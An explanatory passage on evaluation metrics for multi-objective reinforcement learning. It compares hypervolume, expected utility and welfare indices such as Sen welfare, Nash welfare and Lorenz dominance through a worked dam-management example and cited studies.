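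A weight on raw returns acts as an exchange rate between objectives. Tripling the scores on an objective has the same effect as tripling every user's weight on it, so uniform weights in the new units represent a different population of users. When objectives have market prices, the prices change with the units and rescaling makes no difference. But many test problems combine quantities such as speed and energy use, for which nobody has set an exchange rate.

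Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, warn that differing reward scales may bias expected utility and make it misleading on non-convex problems. In one of their tests, a robot had to find objects, stay hidden and explore, with weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 respectively. Their method, PASTA, had average returns of 49.5, 265.1 and 23.7 on these objectives, while a simpler version with one setting held fixed had 20.2, 302.6 and 12.8. The simpler version's return was 14% higher for stealth, but less than half as high for search and about half as high for exploration.

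On returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, PASTA had a hypervolume of 0.280 and the simpler version 0.074. On raw returns, however, the simpler version had the higher utility, 216.4 against 195.3. Stealth accounted for 98% of the simpler version's utility because stealth returns were much larger than the others. The difference in utility between the two versions was only about half the simpler version's standard deviation across training runs.

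Whether 216.4 is misleading depends on what the weight of 0.7 means. If the user would exchange raw points at these rates, the simpler version serves them better on average. If they meant that stealth should have 70% of the influence, the weighted sum of raw returns gives stealth far too much influence. In training, Murillo-González and colleagues rescaled the returns before applying the weights, so the weights meant something different there than in the evaluation.

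The warning combines two separate problems: differing reward scales and concave regions of the front. Differing scales can distort expected utility on convex fronts as well, and rescaling can correct this. Rescaling does not help with concave regions, because a weighted sum of rescaled returns is still a weighted sum.

Rescaling also makes the result depend on which range we use. If we rescale each objective so that 0 and 1 are the worst and best scores among the compared methods, a third method can change how two others rank, as can happen when a hypervolume reference point is taken from pooled results. For example, (4, 1) and (1, 3) both score 0.5 when only those two are compared. Adding a method that returns (7, 0) puts (1, 3) ahead by 0.5 to 0.42, while adding one that returns (0, 5) instead puts (4, 1) ahead by 0.5 to 0.375.

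### Non-linear users and what they cost

Nothing in the formula for expected utility requires linear users. Suppose a share p of the dam's users judge a policy by the smaller of its two scores, and the rest are linear with uniform weights. The expected utilities are

- A: 7.75 − 6.75p
- B: 6
- C: 7 − 3p

Compromises now affect the ranking. A ranks first when fewer than a fifth of the users judge by the smaller score, C when the share is between a fifth and a third, and B when it is above a third.

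To test IPRO, a method for learning Pareto fronts, *Divide and Conquer* (2024) computed maximum utility loss over randomly generated non-linear utility functions that never fall when an objective improves. To create each function, the researchers divided the range of each objective into six parts to form a grid and drew a random positive slope for each cell. They added up the slopes to get the utility at each point, then rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

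One test problem was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine looks for treasure while saving fuel. Its Pareto front has concave regions. Two methods that can find only the policies a user with a linear utility function might choose did much worse than IPRO on this problem. If all users had linear utility functions, a method that found all of these policies would have no loss.

This approach requires more assumptions than choosing weights. *Divide and Conquer* acknowledges that its random functions are biased towards risk aversion. The researcher must also put different users' utilities on a common scale. Multiplying one user's utility function by ten doesn't change which policy they choose, but it gives them ten times the influence on the average and may make their loss the largest. In the dam example, both kinds of user assign 6 to (6, 6), which is a reasonable way to align their scales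 but not the only one possible. *Divide and Conquer* gives all its functions the same range, from 0 at the nadir point to 1 at the point that combines the best scores on each objective. The result depends on these two points, much as hypervolume depends on its reference point.

The order of averaging and applying the utility function also begins to matter. If users care about each individual run (ESR), the researcher has to apply the utility function to each run's return before averaging.

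Non-linear utilities also make training harder. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) explains that rewards then no longer add up over time, as many standard learning methods assume they do. Murillo-González and colleagues tested a utility function that judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Such a function can in principle select any policy on the Pareto front, but training with it was unstable and led to an average hypervolume of 0.122, compared with 0.199 for weighted sums. Evaluation can still include users with non-linear utilities, because a metric only scores finished policies. Researchers can therefore train with weighted sums and test the result on users who want a compromise.

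### Is the prior arbitrary?

Hayes and colleagues say that expected utility is meaningful only with a good prior, and uniform weights may seem as arbitrary as a reference point. The usual reply is that researchers state the prior openly, so anyone who disagrees with it can use another. If a paper publishes its value vectors, readers can recompute the metric for the users they care about. For the dam, they can also see for which linear priors A scores higher than C.

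The prior in expected utility is a claim about users, so evidence can support or refute it. This is a stronger argument for expected utility than openness, since researchers can also publish and vary a reference point. In the mining example of Roijers and colleagues, the weights are market prices, so past prices show which weights are common. It is much harder to find evidence that (−5, −5) is a better reference point for the dam than (−10, −10).

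The Nile dams have no comparable record of what users want, so uniform weights would be a guess. Maximum utility loss can be computed without knowing how common each kind of user is, but someone still has to decide which users to include. Without such a record, researchers can report expected utility under several priors, including some that cover users with non-linear utility functions. If the same method scores highest under all of them, the choice of prior matters little. If the top method changes, as it does for A, B and C, the comparison depends on facts about the users that the researchers do not have.

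## How do welfare indices work, and when do they apply?

A welfare index assigns a policy a number based on its total return and how equally that return is spread across the objectives. The dam user who judges a policy by the smaller of its two scores is using a simple welfare index. Economists developed these indices to compare income distributions, in which each number is one person's income. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, they also make most sense when each objective measures how well a person or group does.

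### When equality between objectives matters

In transport planning, for example, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, trained agents to lay out a new transport line in Xi'an and in Amsterdam. They sorted each city's areas into two to ten groups by house price. Each objective is the percentage of one group's travel demand that the line satisfies, so a policy with very unequal returns leaves some groups badly served. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) gives similar examples, such as a care programme that divides health workers' visits among patients.

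The usual way to evaluate such policies is to add up every user's returns. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) argues against this because maximizing the total may sacrifice some users.

In Deep Sea Treasure, by contrast, the objectives are treasure and fuel, so nobody is treated unfairly if the submarine finds a lot of treasure and burns a lot of fuel. Software can still compute an equality index, but the result has no clear meaning. Michailidis and colleagues report hypervolume and expected utility for this problem, but no welfare score.

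The dam problem is an intermediate case. Water supply matters to people downstream and flood safety to people upstream, so equality between the objectives could matter, but only if a point of supply benefits one group about as much as a point of flood safety benefits the other. We assume it does. The Nile model is harder because two of its four objectives concern Egypt, so an index that treats all four equally would give Egypt twice as much influence as Sudan or Ethiopia.

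Even when each objective stands for one person, the returns may not be comparable. Adikari and colleagues learn each objective from a different teacher, who compares pairs of short stretches of behaviour. Their model predicts each choice from the difference between the two stretches' total rewards. If the stretches are equally long, adding a constant to one teacher's reward at every step leaves all predictions unchanged. Returns of 108 and 4 for two teachers could therefore fit their choices as well as returns of 8 and 4.

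The choice of units also determines what counts as equal. Suppose one group wants to make 1,000 trips a day and another wants 100. A line that carries 100 trips for the first group and 10 for the second satisfies 10% of each group's demand, so the groups are equal if we measure the percentage of demand satisfied but very unequal if we count trips.

The choice of groups matters too. Suppose a line satisfies 3%, 9%, 3% and 9% of the demand of four groups with equal demand. If a planner merges the first two groups and the last two, the line satisfies 6% of each merged group's demand, and the inequality disappears from the data.

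### Transfers and Lorenz dominance

The *Pigou-Dalton principle* holds that a distribution becomes fairer if we move some return from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without changing the total or reversing which group is better off. For example, moving 2 points from supply to flood safety turns (8, 4) into (6, 6). Michailidis and colleagues allow transfers as large as the whole gap between the groups, but moving 4 points would turn (8, 4) into (4, 8), which is just as unequal. To preserve the order, a transfer can be at most half the gap.

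To compare policies by this principle, we sort each policy's returns from worst-off to best-off and take running totals. The result is the *Lorenz vector*. If v₍₁₎ is the smallest return and v₍d₎ the largest, it is

L(v) = (v₍₁₎, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎, …, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎ + … + v₍d₎)

One policy *Lorenz-dominates* another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. In the dam example, (6, 6) has the Lorenz vector (6, 12), (8, 4) has (4, 12) and (10, 1) has (1, 11). The compromise, (6, 6), therefore Lorenz-dominates the other two, although it Pareto-dominates neither. It also Lorenz-dominates (4, 8) and (1, 10), because sorting gives them the same Lorenz vectors as (8, 4) and (10, 1).

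A Pigou-Dalton transfer raises at least one running total and lowers none, so it produces a policy that Lorenz-dominates the original. A Pareto improvement does the same, so every policy on the *Lorenz front*, the set of policies that no other policy Lorenz-dominates, is also on the Pareto front.

Michailidis and colleagues report the returns of two transport lines for three groups, in units of one ten-thousandth: (52, 61, 47) and (33, 63, 50). Neither line Pareto-dominates the other, because the first serves the first group better and the second serves the other two slightly better. But their Lorenz vectors are (47, 99, 160) and (33, 83, 146), so the first line Lorenz-dominates the second.

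Lorenz dominance can still leave very unequal policies on the front. In an example from Michailidis and colleagues, (8, 0) has the Lorenz vector (0, 8) and (3, 4) has (3, 7). Neither dominates the other, because (3, 4) has the higher minimum and (8, 0) has the higher total, so (8, 0) stays on the front even though it gives one group nothing.

It can also be too strict. For the dam it leaves only (6, 6), so the operator has nothing to choose from. Michailidis and colleagues therefore introduce a parameter λ between 0 and 1 and compare the vectors

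λ × (sorted returns) + (1 − λ) × (Lorenz vector)

At λ = 0, this is ordinary Lorenz dominance. When 0 < λ ≤ 1/3, (8, 4) and (4, 8) join (6, 6) on the front. Above 1/3, the two specialists join as well. Michailidis and colleagues prove that raising λ never removes a policy from the front.

Even at λ = 1, the criterion can be stricter than Pareto dominance, because it still ignores which group gets which return. The paper gives the example of (4, 2) and (1, 3). Neither Pareto-dominates the other, but after sorting they become (2, 4) and (1, 3), and the first is higher in both positions.

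### The Gini coefficient and Sen welfare

We need a number to rank the pairs that Lorenz dominance can't. The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality using a curve that shows what share of the total goes to each worst-off fraction of groups. With perfect equality, the curve is a diagonal. The coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal.

With two groups, the Gini coefficient is one half minus the worse-off group's share of the total. In (8, 4) that share is a third, so the coefficient is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. It is 0 for (6, 6) and about 0.41 for (10, 1).

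*Sen welfare*, named after the economist Amartya Sen, multiplies the total return by one minus the Gini coefficient:

SW(v) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_d) × (1 − GI(v))

The policy (8, 4) has a total of 12, and the penalty for inequality reduces this by a sixth, to a score of 10. The compromise (6, 6) has no penalty and scores 12, while (10, 1) has a total of 11 but scores 6.5. If we score each set by its best policy, B scores 12, C scores 10 and A scores 6.5.

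For non-negative returns with a positive total, this formula is a weighted sum in disguise. Let s be the smaller of two returns and l the larger. The Gini coefficient is then

GI = 1/2 − s/(s + l) = (l − s) / (2(s + l))

If we multiply the total by one minus this number, the total cancels out of the second term:

SW = (s + l) − (l − s)/2 = 1.5s + 0.5l

An extra point for the worse-off group therefore counts three times as much as an extra point for the better-off group. With d objectives, the Gini coefficient is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of returns, divided by d times the total. The k-th smallest return is the larger one in k − 1 pairs and the smaller one in d − k pairs. Collecting these terms gives

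SW(v) = Σₖ (2d − 2k + 1)/d × v₍ₖ₎

With three objectives, the weights are 5/3, 1 and 1/3, and the two transport lines score about 151 and 126. With ten objectives, the weights run from 1.9 to 0.1, so a point for the worst-off group counts nineteen times as much as one for the best-off group. The index therefore emphasizes the worst-off group more when the same population is divided into more groups.

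The derivation doesn't show that three to one, or nineteen to one, is the right ratio. Theorems in this field help to clarify ethical values but don't require anyone to endorse them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues use Sen welfare for comparison in *Lorenz Conditioned Networks for Fair Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of their work, and say that decision-makers may prefer other welfare functions.

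The Gini coefficient also has two versions. Michailidis and colleagues write that it reaches 1 when a single group receives everything. Under the area definition, however, its maximum is 1/2 with two groups and 9/10 with ten. Some researchers multiply it by d/(d − 1) so that the maximum is always 1. With two objectives, this makes Sen welfare twice the smaller return. B would still score 12, but C would fall to 8 and A to 2. A paper that reports Sen welfare should state which version of the Gini coefficient it uses.

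### Other welfare functions

Siddique and colleagues use the *generalised Gini* function, which lets the researcher choose the weights. It sorts the returns from smallest to largest and takes a weighted sum

GG(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + w_d v₍d₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_d > 0

Sen welfare is the special case with the weights derived above. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this family is attractive. Sorting makes it impartial, because no group has its own weight. Decreasing weights make it favour Pigou-Dalton transfers, and positive weights mean that raising any group's return raises the score.

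The generalised Gini function is also a weighted sum of the entries of the Lorenz vector. For two objectives, Sen welfare is the first entry plus half the second, so (8, 4), with the Lorenz vector (4, 12), gets 4 + 6 = 10. If one policy Lorenz-dominates another, every generalised Gini function therefore ranks it higher. For the dam, (6, 6) ranks first for any positive, decreasing weights.

If all the weight falls on the smallest return, we get the *maximin rule*, which scores a policy only by its worst-off group's return. The rule is simple, but it ranks (6, 6) and (6, 20) equally, although the second policy gives one group much more without giving the other less. Equal weights give the plain total, which does not account for inequality.

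*Nash welfare* is the product of the returns. Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier work on fairness mostly used the maximin rule and the generalised Gini function, and recommend Nash welfare for its axiomatic properties. Changing the units of one objective multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. For a single policy with positive returns, Nash welfare equals hypervolume measured from zero, so it favours balanced policies in the same way.

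The table compares these indices. For the sets, it shows the score of the best policy. The last two columns show two additional policies.

| Index | A | B | C | (9, 3) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 11 | 12 | 12 | **12** | 10 |
| Nash welfare | 10 | **36** | 32 | **27** | 25 |
| Sen welfare | 6.5 | **12** | 10 | 9 | **10** |
| Smaller return | 1 | **6** | 4 | 3 | **5** |

All the indices that take account of inequality rank B first. They rank (9, 3) and (5, 5) differently because the Lorenz vectors of these policies are (3, 12) and (5, 10), so neither Lorenz-dominates the other. Nash welfare ranks (9, 3) higher because its larger total outweighs its inequality, while Sen welfare and the maximin rule rank (5, 5) higher. Generalised Gini functions whose weights add up to 1 rank (5, 5) higher when the weight on the smaller return exceeds 2/3. Choosing between these two policies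 requires deciding how much total return to give up for equality.

### From one policy to a set

All these indices score a single policy, whereas hypervolume and expected utility score a set. To compare sets, researchers also need a rule for combining the scores of the policies in each set. The rule makes no difference for A, B and C, because all policies within a set have the same Sen welfare.

Adding (10, 1) to B leaves the best Sen score at 12 but lowers the average from 12 to 9.25, even though the larger set dominates B and nobody has to choose the new policy. The average is therefore not Pareto-compliant, and a method can raise its score by discarding policies.

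The best score avoids this problem. Raising any return raises Sen welfare, so a set can't have a lower best score than a set it dominates. But the two can tie, as here, so the best score is not strictly Pareto-compliant. It measures the utility a single decision-maker would get from the set if their utility function were Sen welfare. Having more policies to choose from does not in itself raise the score.

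The average welfare score of the policies in a set is more useful than the best score if whoever chooses from the set may ignore equality. It estimates how the groups would fare if every policy were equally likely to be chosen. The lowest score would be more informative if a guarantee is needed, because every policy in the set scores at least that well. Both measures reflect how well the set keeps the decision-maker from choosing a low-scoring policy, whereas the best score shows only the highest welfare the set makes possible.

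Michailidis and colleagues define Sen welfare for one policy but report one score for each method, and the definition doesn't specify how they combined the policies' scores. One of their results suggests that they averaged them. When they raised λ, so that their method accepted less equal policies, hypervolume increased but Sen welfare fell. They attribute the fall to accepting less fair policies. Adding such policies lowers an average but can't by itself lower the best score. This is only indirect evidence, since changing λ also changes training and may have made the best policy worse. How they combined the scores matters for their comparison because their method, Lorenz Conditioned Networks, discards unequal policies by design.

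### Equal on average, unequal in every run

Suppose that under a dam policy, a coin toss each year decides whether the outcome is (10, 0) or (0, 10). The policy's value vector is (5, 5), which has a Gini coefficient of 0 and a Sen welfare of 10. But each year one group gets everything and the other gets nothing, so each outcome has a Gini coefficient of 1/2 and a Sen welfare of 5.

Welfare economists call these two views *ex ante* equality, which concerns expectations, and *ex post* equality, which concerns outcomes. They correspond to the two orders of averaging, SER and ESR respectively. The difference is even larger with Nash welfare, because the policy scores 25 on expected returns and 0 on every outcome. Mandal and Gan's definition, the product of expected returns, would give 25.

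Applying Sen welfare to expected returns always gives a score at least as high as averaging the Sen welfare of single runs, because averaging the returns first can cancel out opposite inequalities but can't create new ones. A method can therefore raise its score by adding randomness. If the operator tosses a coin to choose between the two specialists in A, the expected returns are (5.5, 5.5) and Sen welfare rises from 6.5 to 11, although the outcome in any year is as unequal as before.

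Alternating between policies that favor different groups may be acceptable if both groups can store water or money from good years. If a bad year ruins a farm or floods a town, having given both groups an equal chance of disaster does little to help the one that is harmed. A city that builds only one metro line has no later runs in which to compensate the groups it leaves out.

Value vectors alone can't distinguish these cases. A policy that delivers (10, 10) in half of all years and (0, 0) in the other half also has the value vector (5, 5), but its groups always do equally well. To tell it apart from the coin-tossing policy, researchers have to record the returns of single runs. This problem does not arise in the transport experiments of Michailidis and colleagues, because the environment and all the policies they consider are deterministic, so the expected returns are the actual returns.

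### Negative returns and changes of scale

The Gini coefficient assumes that returns are shares of a positive total, so it can give absurd results when some returns are negative. Its maximum for two non-negative returns is 0.5, but for (10, −8) it is 4.5, because the gap is 18 and the total is only 2. For (5, −5), the total is zero and the coefficient is undefined.

A negative total can reverse the index's ranking of equal and unequal policies. Both (−6, −6) and (−10, −2) have a total of −12. The weighted sum is −12 for the first and −16 for the second, so the equal policy ranks higher. But if a program divides by the absolute value of the total, it gets a Gini coefficient of 1/3 for (−10, −2) and multiplies −12 by 2/3. The unequal policy then scores −8 and ranks above the equal one. Computing the weighted sum directly avoids this error. Nash welfare can't be fixed this way, because the product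 of two negative numbers is positive. It would rank (−3, −3), with 9, above (2, 2), with 4.

Researchers can make all returns positive by adding the same constant to every objective. This raises the weighted sum by the same amount for every policy, so the ranking by Sen welfare stays the same, but the ranking by Nash welfare can change. For example, Nash welfare is 27 for (9, 3) and 25 for (5, 5), but if we subtract 2 from every return, it is 7 for the first policy and 9 for the second.

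The reverse is true for changes of units. If we double all flood-safety scores, B changes from (6, 6) to (6, 12) and C from (8, 4) to (8, 8). Sen welfare now puts C ahead of B by 16 to 15, because C's two scores are now equal and B's are not. Nash welfare still puts B ahead, by 72 to 64.

As with expected utility, rescaling each objective to the range of the compared methods means that adding a method can change how the others rank. Suppose a fourth method returns an extremely unequal policy, (19, 0). Supply scores now run from 1 to 19 and flood-safety scores from 0 to 10. After rescaling, B's (6, 6) becomes about (0.28, 0.6) and C's (8, 4) becomes about (0.39, 0.4), so C overtakes B in Sen welfare, by 0.78 to 0.72. Percentages of satisfied demand, as in the transport experiments, avoid this problem because 0% and 100% mean the same thing whichever methods researchers compare.

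## Can one formula contain all three metrics, and what does it say about why they disagree?

Each of the three metrics ranks a different dam set first.

| Metric | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 19 | 36 | **48** | C, B, A |
| Expected utility, uniform linear users | **7.75** | 6 | 7 | A, C, B |
| Best Sen welfare | 6.5 | **12** | 10 | B, C, A |

The three calculations look unrelated, but they all fit one formula. Tu and colleagues call it an *R2 utility*, after a metric that Hansen and Jaszkiewicz introduced:

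U(S) = average over users u of [the largest u(v) among all v in S]

This is the expected utility formula, except that we now allow any utility functions and any mix of users. It gives the second row of the table with linear utility functions and uniform weights, and the third with a single user whose utility function is Sen welfare. Getting hypervolume from the formula takes more work.

The original R2 metric of Hansen and Jaszkiewicz measures how much utility users lose on average by choosing from a given set instead of a reference set. Maximum utility loss uses the largest such loss instead of the average. These users are assumed to judge a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, with all weights equally likely. Tu and colleagues attribute this choice mostly to convenience.

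Some metrics do not fit the formula. Tu and colleagues prove that adding a policy never lowers an R2 utility, and that a policy never adds more to the utility of a set than to that of any of its subsets. For example, (6, 6) adds 25 to the hypervolume of A but only 4 to that of A and C combined. The average Sen welfare of a set's policies is not an R2 utility, because it falls when we add (10, 1) to B.

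These two properties also help when an operator can consider only a few policies. If we repeatedly pick the policy that adds most to the score, we get at least 63% of the best score possible with that number of policies, provided that no utility is negative. If we chose two of the five dam policies by hypervolume this way, we would pick (6, 6) first and then one of C's policies, for a score of 44, while the best pair, C, scores 48.

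### Hypervolume as the share of satisfied users

Suppose each user of the dam has a target for water supply and a target for flood safety. A policy is worth 1 to them if it meets both targets and 0 otherwise. We draw the pair of targets uniformly at random from the square between (0, 0) and (10, 10).

The policy (6, 6) satisfies the 36% of users whose targets are both at most 6. C satisfies a user if either of its policies meets both targets. The targets it can meet fill the region that hypervolume measures, so C satisfies 48% of users, while A satisfies 19%. Hypervolume divided by the area of the square is therefore the average, over all users, of the best utility each user can get from the set.

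The same holds for any number of objectives. *The Relationship Between the Covered Fraction, Completeness and Hypervolume Indicators* (Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca, 2011) shows that if we draw a target at random from a box, the probability that the set attains it is the hypervolume divided by the box's volume.

Hypervolume and linear expected utility disagree about A because they assume different kinds of users. A linear user accepts a high score on one objective as compensation for a low score on the other. A user with targets gains nothing from exceeding a target, so (10, 1) fails the nine users in ten who want more than 1 point of flood safety.

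They also explain why a distant reference point favours specialists. If we draw targets from the square between (−10, −10) and (10, 10), half of all users have one positive target and one negative target, which every dam policy meets. These users in effect care about only one objective, and A satisfies all of them.

### The same score from different users

*Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020) derives hypervolume from another population. Each user wants the objectives in a fixed proportion, given by a direction λ, which is a list of positive numbers whose squares add up to 1. All directions are equally likely. For d objectives and a reference point r,

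HV(S, r) = c_d × average over λ of [the largest value, over v in S, of (minᵢ max(0, (vᵢ − rᵢ)/λᵢ))^d]

The constant c_d is π^(d/2) / (2^d × Γ(d/2 + 1)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For two objectives, the constant is π/4.

With two objectives, this works because the minimum in the formula is the distance from the reference point to the edge of a policy's rectangle, measured along a ray in the direction λ. A thin wedge around that ray has an area proportional to the square of this distance, and the wedges add up to the covered area.

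We can check the formula on a set containing only (1, 1), which covers a square of area 1 when the reference point is (0, 0). Let λ be (cos θ, sin θ), with θ spread evenly between 0 and π/2. For angles up to π/4, cos θ is at least as large as sin θ, so the minimum is 1/cos θ and the user's utility is 1/cos² θ. The integral of 1/cos² θ is tan θ, which rises from 0 to 1 over this range, so the average utility is 1/(π/4) = 4/π. By symmetry, the other half of the users have the same average. Multiplying by c₂ = π/4 gives 1, the area of the square.

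So hypervolume describes both users with all-or-nothing targets and users who want the objectives in a fixed proportion and whose utility grows with the square of their progress. The two groups are closely related, because each proportion pools all the targets along one ray. But we can't tell from the hypervolume score alone which kind of user we have assumed.

### Sets with one policy

If a set contains only one policy, users have nothing to choose from, and the metrics differ only in how they combine that policy's scores. Hypervolume with its reference point at zero is the product of the scores, which is Nash welfare. Sen welfare gives the lower of two scores three times the weight of the higher one. Expected utility under uniformly distributed weights is the mean of the scores, because each objective has the same average weight.

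With two objectives, let m be the mean of the two scores and g the distance of each score from the mean. For (8, 4), m is 6 and g is 2. The three metrics are then

- hypervolume: m² − g²
- expected utility: m
- Sen welfare: 2m − g

Expected utility does not depend on inequality, Sen welfare falls in proportion to it, and hypervolume falls with its square. We can compare these penalties in the same units by finding, for each metric, the policy with two equal scores that has the same value as a given policy.

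| Policy | Expected utility | Hypervolume | Sen welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (8, 4) | 6 | 5.66 | 5 |
| (10, 1) | 5.5 | 3.16 | 3.25 |

For instance, (8, 4) and (5.66, 5.66) have the same hypervolume, because both cover an area of 32. Hypervolume penalises moderate inequality less than Sen welfare does, but extreme inequality slightly more.

Welfare economists have long asked how much of the total to give up for equality, and the plain sum, the product and sums weighted by rank are all established answers. Part of the disagreement between the metrics comes from differences in this trade-off. When the objectives don't represent people, as with treasure and fuel, choosing the product over the mean instead expresses a view about how far one objective can make up for the other.

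The rest of the disagreement comes from letting users choose among the policies in a set. None of the three metrics scores (10, 1) above (8, 4) or (6, 6) when each is the only policy available, yet expected utility ranks A first. Each of A's policies has a mean of 5.5, but the set scores 7.75 because different users choose different specialists. Choice adds 2.25 to A's expected utility, 1 to C's and nothing to B's.

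C's lead in hypervolume also depends on having a choice of policies, since each of its policies covers 32 on its own, less than the 36 of (6, 6). Best Sen welfare involves only one user, so a second policy helps only if that user prefers it to the first. Two researchers who disagree about A, B and C may therefore be disagreeing about how to value balance between the objectives, or about how much users differ.

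### When the metrics must agree

When one set dominates another, none of the three metrics can rank the dominating set lower, because no user does worse with it. Tu and colleagues prove this for every R2 utility in which no user is worse off when an objective improves.

The metrics can still give two sets the same score, but not always in the same cases. In the earlier examples, adding (4, 4) to A left linear expected utility unchanged, and adding (10, 1) to B left best Sen welfare unchanged. Hypervolume measured from (0, 0) rose in both cases.

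So if a published score ranks a dominated set higher, the researchers either departed from the formula or made an error. They may have averaged welfare over all policies instead of taking the best, drawn different random users for each set, or used inaccurate value vectors.

When neither set dominates, the metrics may disagree, as with A, B and C. Even when they all agree, some users may be worse off with the higher-scoring set. The policy (6, 6) beats (7, 3) on all three metrics, by 36 to 21, 6 to 5 and 12 to 8, but a linear user with a weight of 0.9 on supply gets 6.6 from (7, 3) and 6 from (6, 6).

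### Why adding more metrics does not help

Zitzler and colleagues proved that, in general, no finite number of metrics is enough to determine whether one set dominates another from the two sets' separate scores. Their theorem assumes that there are at least two objectives and that every list of real numbers is a possible value vector.

The proof is a counting argument. It uses a sloping line on which no point dominates another. Every collection of two or more points on this line is a possible policy set. The number of such collections is a larger infinity than the number of possible lists of k scores, however large k is, so two different collections must have identical scores. One of them contains a point p that the other lacks. That collection dominates the set {p} and the other does not, but the rule has to give the same answer for both.

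This argument relies on infinite sets, but real methods return finite ones. Zitzler and colleagues show that a single number is enough if sets have a limited size, because we can interleave the digits of all the scores and recover the whole set from the result. Such a number is useless as a metric because it doesn't measure how much better one set is than another.

Another of their theorems matters more in practice. It shows that we need at least as many metrics as objectives if we want one policy to score at least as high as another on every metric exactly when it is at least as good on every objective. With nine objectives, hypervolume, expected utility and Sen welfare together can't identify dominance even between single policies.

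Hypervolume averages over users with targets, so it gives the share of targets that a set satisfies but not which ones. One set covers everything that another covers if it satisfies every target the other satisfies. To check this from scores computed separately for each set, we would need a yes or no for every possible target, and there are infinitely many.

A metric that compares two sets directly avoids the problem. Zitzler and colleagues use a version of the approximation ratio, the factor by which we must multiply one set's scores so that the set covers the other. If one set dominates another, it needs a factor of at most 1, and the dominated set needs more than 1. C needs a factor of 1.5 to cover B, and B needs 1.33 to cover C, so neither dominates the other.

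### Choosing the users openly

Ordinary hypervolume treats all targets in the box as equally likely. *Weighted hypervolume* lets the researcher choose another distribution, so that meeting a likely target counts for more than meeting an unlikely one. *Directed Multiobjective Optimization Based on the Weighted Hypervolume Indicator* converts users' preferences into such weights.

*A Bayesian Approach to Portfolio Selection in Multicriteria Group Decision Making* (Emmerich, Deutz and Yevseyeva, 2015) builds the weights from questions that a user can answer. For each objective, the user states a level below which they would reject any policy and a level above which further gains don't matter to them. Between these levels, the probability that they accept the score rises from 0 to 1. If acceptance is independent across objectives, the product of these probabilities is the probability that the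 user accepts the policy.

Suppose the levels for the dam are 3 and 7 on both objectives, and the probability of acceptance rises linearly between them. A score of 4 then has a 25% chance of being accepted, a score of 6 has a 75% chance, and scores of 8 or more are certain to be accepted. We replace each score with its probability and compute ordinary hypervolume from (0, 0). B has a 56% chance of containing an acceptable policy, C has a 44% chance, and A has none. With these targets, hypervolume ranks the sets in the same order as Sen welfare.

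Emmerich and colleagues extend the method to a committee by multiplying the members' acceptance probabilities, assuming that the members decide independently. The product is the chance that the set contains a policy everyone accepts.

These levels give no user a target above 7, so the policies (8, 4) and (7, 4) tie even though the first dominates the second. Emmerich (2026) proves in *Preference-Shaped Expected Hypervolume and R2 Improvement* that weighted hypervolume is strictly Pareto-compliant only if the weights are positive almost everywhere in the box. Spreading a small share of the users over the whole box would restore strict Pareto compliance.

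When neither of two sets dominates the other, a researcher can still favour either one with a strictly compliant metric. Each set covers some targets that the other does not, so the researcher can put most of the weight on targets that only the preferred set covers. For example, A ranks first if most users need at least 9 points on one objective and at most 1 on the other.

Expected utility offers the same freedom through its weights. *Quantitative comparison of approximate solution sets for Bi-criteria optimization problems* (2003) scored sets using a distribution of weights supplied by decision-makers, twelve years before Zintgraf and colleagues proposed the expected utility metric.

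Another option is the original R2 metric, which researchers usually compute from a finite list of weights. This can miss useful policies. With the weights 0, 0.5 and 1 and the ideal point at (10, 10), a set that contains (10, 1), (6, 6) and (1, 10) gains nothing from adding (8, 4), although some users with weights in between would choose it. Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2024), in *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator Achieving Pareto Compliance by Integration*, show how to average over all weights exactly for two objectives, which makes the metric strictly Pareto compliant. They add that an ideal point is often easier to find than a worst-case point. In machine learning, for example, researchers may know the lowest possible error but not the highest.

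For the dam, the average weighted shortfall from (10, 10) is 2 for C, 2.25 for A and 3 for B. Lower is better, so the order is C, A, B, which differs from all three orders in the table at the start.

Emmerich proves that, in general, no weighting of targets makes hypervolume equal to the exact R2 metric. For instance, a policy worth (0, 8) covers no area above (0, 0), so its hypervolume is zero under any weighting. But users who care mostly about flood safety still prefer it to (0, 0), and the R2 metric includes their gain.

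### Are users with targets realistic?

Someone could object that this is only algebra, since writing hypervolume as an average over imaginary users doesn't show that any real user resembles them.

With a single objective, targets are less artificial than they look. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* proves that if someone satisfies Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, we can't tell whether they maximise expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. The utility of an amount is then the probability that it meets the target.

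*On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that this equivalence can fail with several objectives. For example, it fails for a user who judges a policy by the larger of its two scores. Raising supply from 0 to 10 is worth 10 points to them if flood safety is 0, but nothing if flood safety is already 10. But for a user who must meet both targets, more flood safety can never make extra supply less valuable.

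Some decisions do involve several targets. *Decision Making with Multiattribute Performance Targets* gives the example of a company developing a product, which might set its targets for cost, quality and features at the best levels that competing products achieve. The dam would be another example if a regulator set minimum levels for it.

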